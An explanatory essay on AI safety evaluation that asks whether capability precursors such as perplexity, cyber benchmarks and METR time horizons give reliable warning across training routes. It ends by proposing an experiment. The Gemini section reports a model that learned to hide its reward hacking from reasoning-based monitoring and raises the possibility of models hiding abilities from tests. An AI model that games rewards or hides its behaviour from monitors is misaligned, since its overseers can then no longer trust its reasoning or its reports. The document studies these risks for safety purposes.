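OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If that is right, low perplexity should be an early sign of dangerous capabilities, before post-training brings them out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that better measures are needed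 and calls perplexity a good candidate for one of them.

OpenAI published losses for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pretraining has therefore improved sharply while developers have also relied on reinforcement learning, so comparing this year's finished models with last year's cannot show which of the two produced a gain.

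Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gets closer to an answer by comparing reasoning models that have the same perplexity and whose weights anyone can download. The outcome measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of training data.

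A perplexity alarm would therefore go out of date. If a developer calibrated one today and a model reached it a year later, the model would, by Ivanov's estimate, be more capable than the calibration predicted by about six months of progress at the frontier of open models (range four to nine months). The developer could correct for steady drift by raising the perplexity threshold slightly each year, but a burst of progress in post-training would make the correction too small.

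Perplexity is still informative after reinforcement learning, since about half of the progress disappears when it is held constant. But the other half includes every improvement outside general training, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer, so it does not measure reinforcement learning alone. And because the index describes general ability, a model could follow the average relation between perplexity and the index while being far more dangerous than average at one task. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or whether it would hold if developers agreed to cap perplexity and put all their effort into other methods.

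### Claude Mythos Preview: finding and exploiting flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could secure their software. Anthropic described a leap in finding software flaws and in writing code that exploits them, the same two skills as in the earlier invented example. The evidence for the leap is much stronger for one skill than for the other.

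Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring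 data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was probably mostly that it made fewer mistakes and better judged which flaws were serious.

Epoch AI measured the two skills in different ways and could not quantify the gain in finding flaws, so the evidence does not establish that the skills improved by different amounts. If they did, a precursor based on finding flaws would have understated the change.

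It also does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model fits earlier trends after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. If size was the main cause, the case would suggest that two skills can separate under scaling too, which would be more awkward for developers. Anthropic could test the explanations by comparing versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same budget for each.

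Another finding, that easy tests stop being informative, bears on precursors whatever caused the jump. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Scores were close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which concealed the gap between the models.

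The timing of tests also matters. An early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through development, was about as good as GPT-5.5 on the cybersecurity index, but the version Anthropic released in April was much stronger. Anyone who tested only the early version would have missed most of the jump, even with a perfect precursor.

The index also mixes scores from single attempts with scores that count a success if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. Better reliability affects these scores differently. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 10% to 40%, the single-attempt score quadruples, while the score for 16 attempts rises only from 81% to almost 100%. A developer who calibrates a precursor needs to keep the number of attempts fixed, or a change in scoring could look like an effect of the training route.

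### Gemini: an indicator under direct pressure

Developers also watch for signs of bad behaviour, which reinforcement learning can weaken much more directly. A model that reasons in writing before it answers will often mention that it is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, and reading the model's reasoning is an easy way to catch them.

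Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally sensitive to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

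| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted hacking-related terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the 26% reflects an increase in the number of hacks, then every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 460.

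In a comparison run, Google hid the reasoning from the part of the system that gave the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning hacking because training put pressure on that indicator, not because of reinforcement learning alone. Google analysed a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

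This indicator measured behaviour, whereas a capability precursor measures what a model can do. The result suggests that if a developer penalised a model for doing well on a precursor test, the model might learn to do badly on the test while keeping the dangerous ability. It does not show that reinforcement learning makes precursors unreliable in general.

Cheng adds the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

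### Measuring a fast-moving capability

Checking any of these relations requires a reliable measure of the dangerous capability, and recent models make that difficult. The best-known general measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, and Anthropic's risk reports come three to six months apart.

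METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. An alarm set at a particular horizon could therefore go off about four months early or late because of errors in the human timings alone.

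The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The same proportional increase in human task time may also not mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alarm set at one-tenth of a dangerous horizon would give far less notice in the lower range.

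Models can also perform differently at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated models' time horizons at an 80% success rate from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap corresponds to about 18 months of progress.

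Some of that gap may come from differences in what the companies counted as a task or a success. If most of the gap is real, a precursor calibrated on benchmarks would tend to raise false alarms about automated research at work. The benchmarks could still miss a dangerous skill they do not test.

### A test across training routes

An experiment could directly measure how well a precursor carries over by comparing it across drivers at the same level of success on the dangerous task, or on a safe substitute such as breaking into a sealed practice network. This design would adapt the yeast work of Dai and colleagues, who compared the warnings from different drivers at the same resilience.

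1. Train a series of models with increasing compute and the same light post-training. These form the scaling route.
2. Take base models from the middle of that series and give them increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on a narrow kind of task, such as exploiting known flaws. Repeat this with several kinds of task, saving each model at regular intervals.
3. Measure the precursor and the dangerous task separately for every saved model, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts.
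4. Compare precursor scores between models from different routes that succeed equally often at the dangerous task.
5. Fit the relation between the two measures on the scaling route alone, and fix the alarm before looking at the other results.
6. Apply the alarm to the models trained by reinforcement learning and count its errors. Then calibrate on those models and predict the scaled ones.

Step 4 shows whether the precursor depends on the route, and step 6 shows how much harm that dependence would do in practice. Suppose the developer sets the alarm at the score that corresponds to 25% success under scaling, and regards 50% as unacceptable. A run counts as a missed alarm if the model reaches 50% before the alarm sounds, and as a false alarm if the alarm sounds while success is below 25%. The experimenter should also record how much training takes place between the alarm and 50% success, because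 an alarm that sounds one training step before 50% isn't missed but is of little use.

Some errors would occur even if the route made no difference, so the experimenter should leave some scaled models out of the calibration and count the errors on those as well. Only the excess errors under reinforcement learning are evidence against the precursor carrying over. Another group, given the same amount of reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, would show whether the problem comes from narrow targeting or from reinforcement learning of any kind.

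The models would also need to attempt the tasks. If post-training taught some of them to refuse requests about hacking, their low scores would reflect refusals rather than ability. Testing versions without that safety training, inside a secure laboratory, would avoid the problem.

The main obstacle is sample size. If an alarm misses nothing in 10 independent training runs, the true rate of missed alarms could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 runs without a miss. Sixty saved versions from one run would not be enough, because they share the same history. Estimating each success rate also takes many attempts. With 100 attempts at a true rate of 25%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

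Three studies have done parts of this test. Ruan and colleagues calibrated on weaker models and predicted stronger ones, but they did not separate scaling from targeted reinforcement learning. Ivanov separated progress in general training from other progress, but used a general index and did not count alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* calibrated warnings on repeated training runs of small models. None of these studies matched models from the two routes on a dangerous capability and then tested an alarm from one route on the other.

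Researchers could afford to run a small version of this test on open models, since some developers publish both a base model and versions with further training. They would have to replace the dangerous task with an easy one, because small models cannot carry out serious attacks. If a precursor failed in this test, developers would have good reason to distrust it when the training route changes. If it succeeded, they would still need to repeat the test as models grew, because larger models may gain different abilities from the same training.
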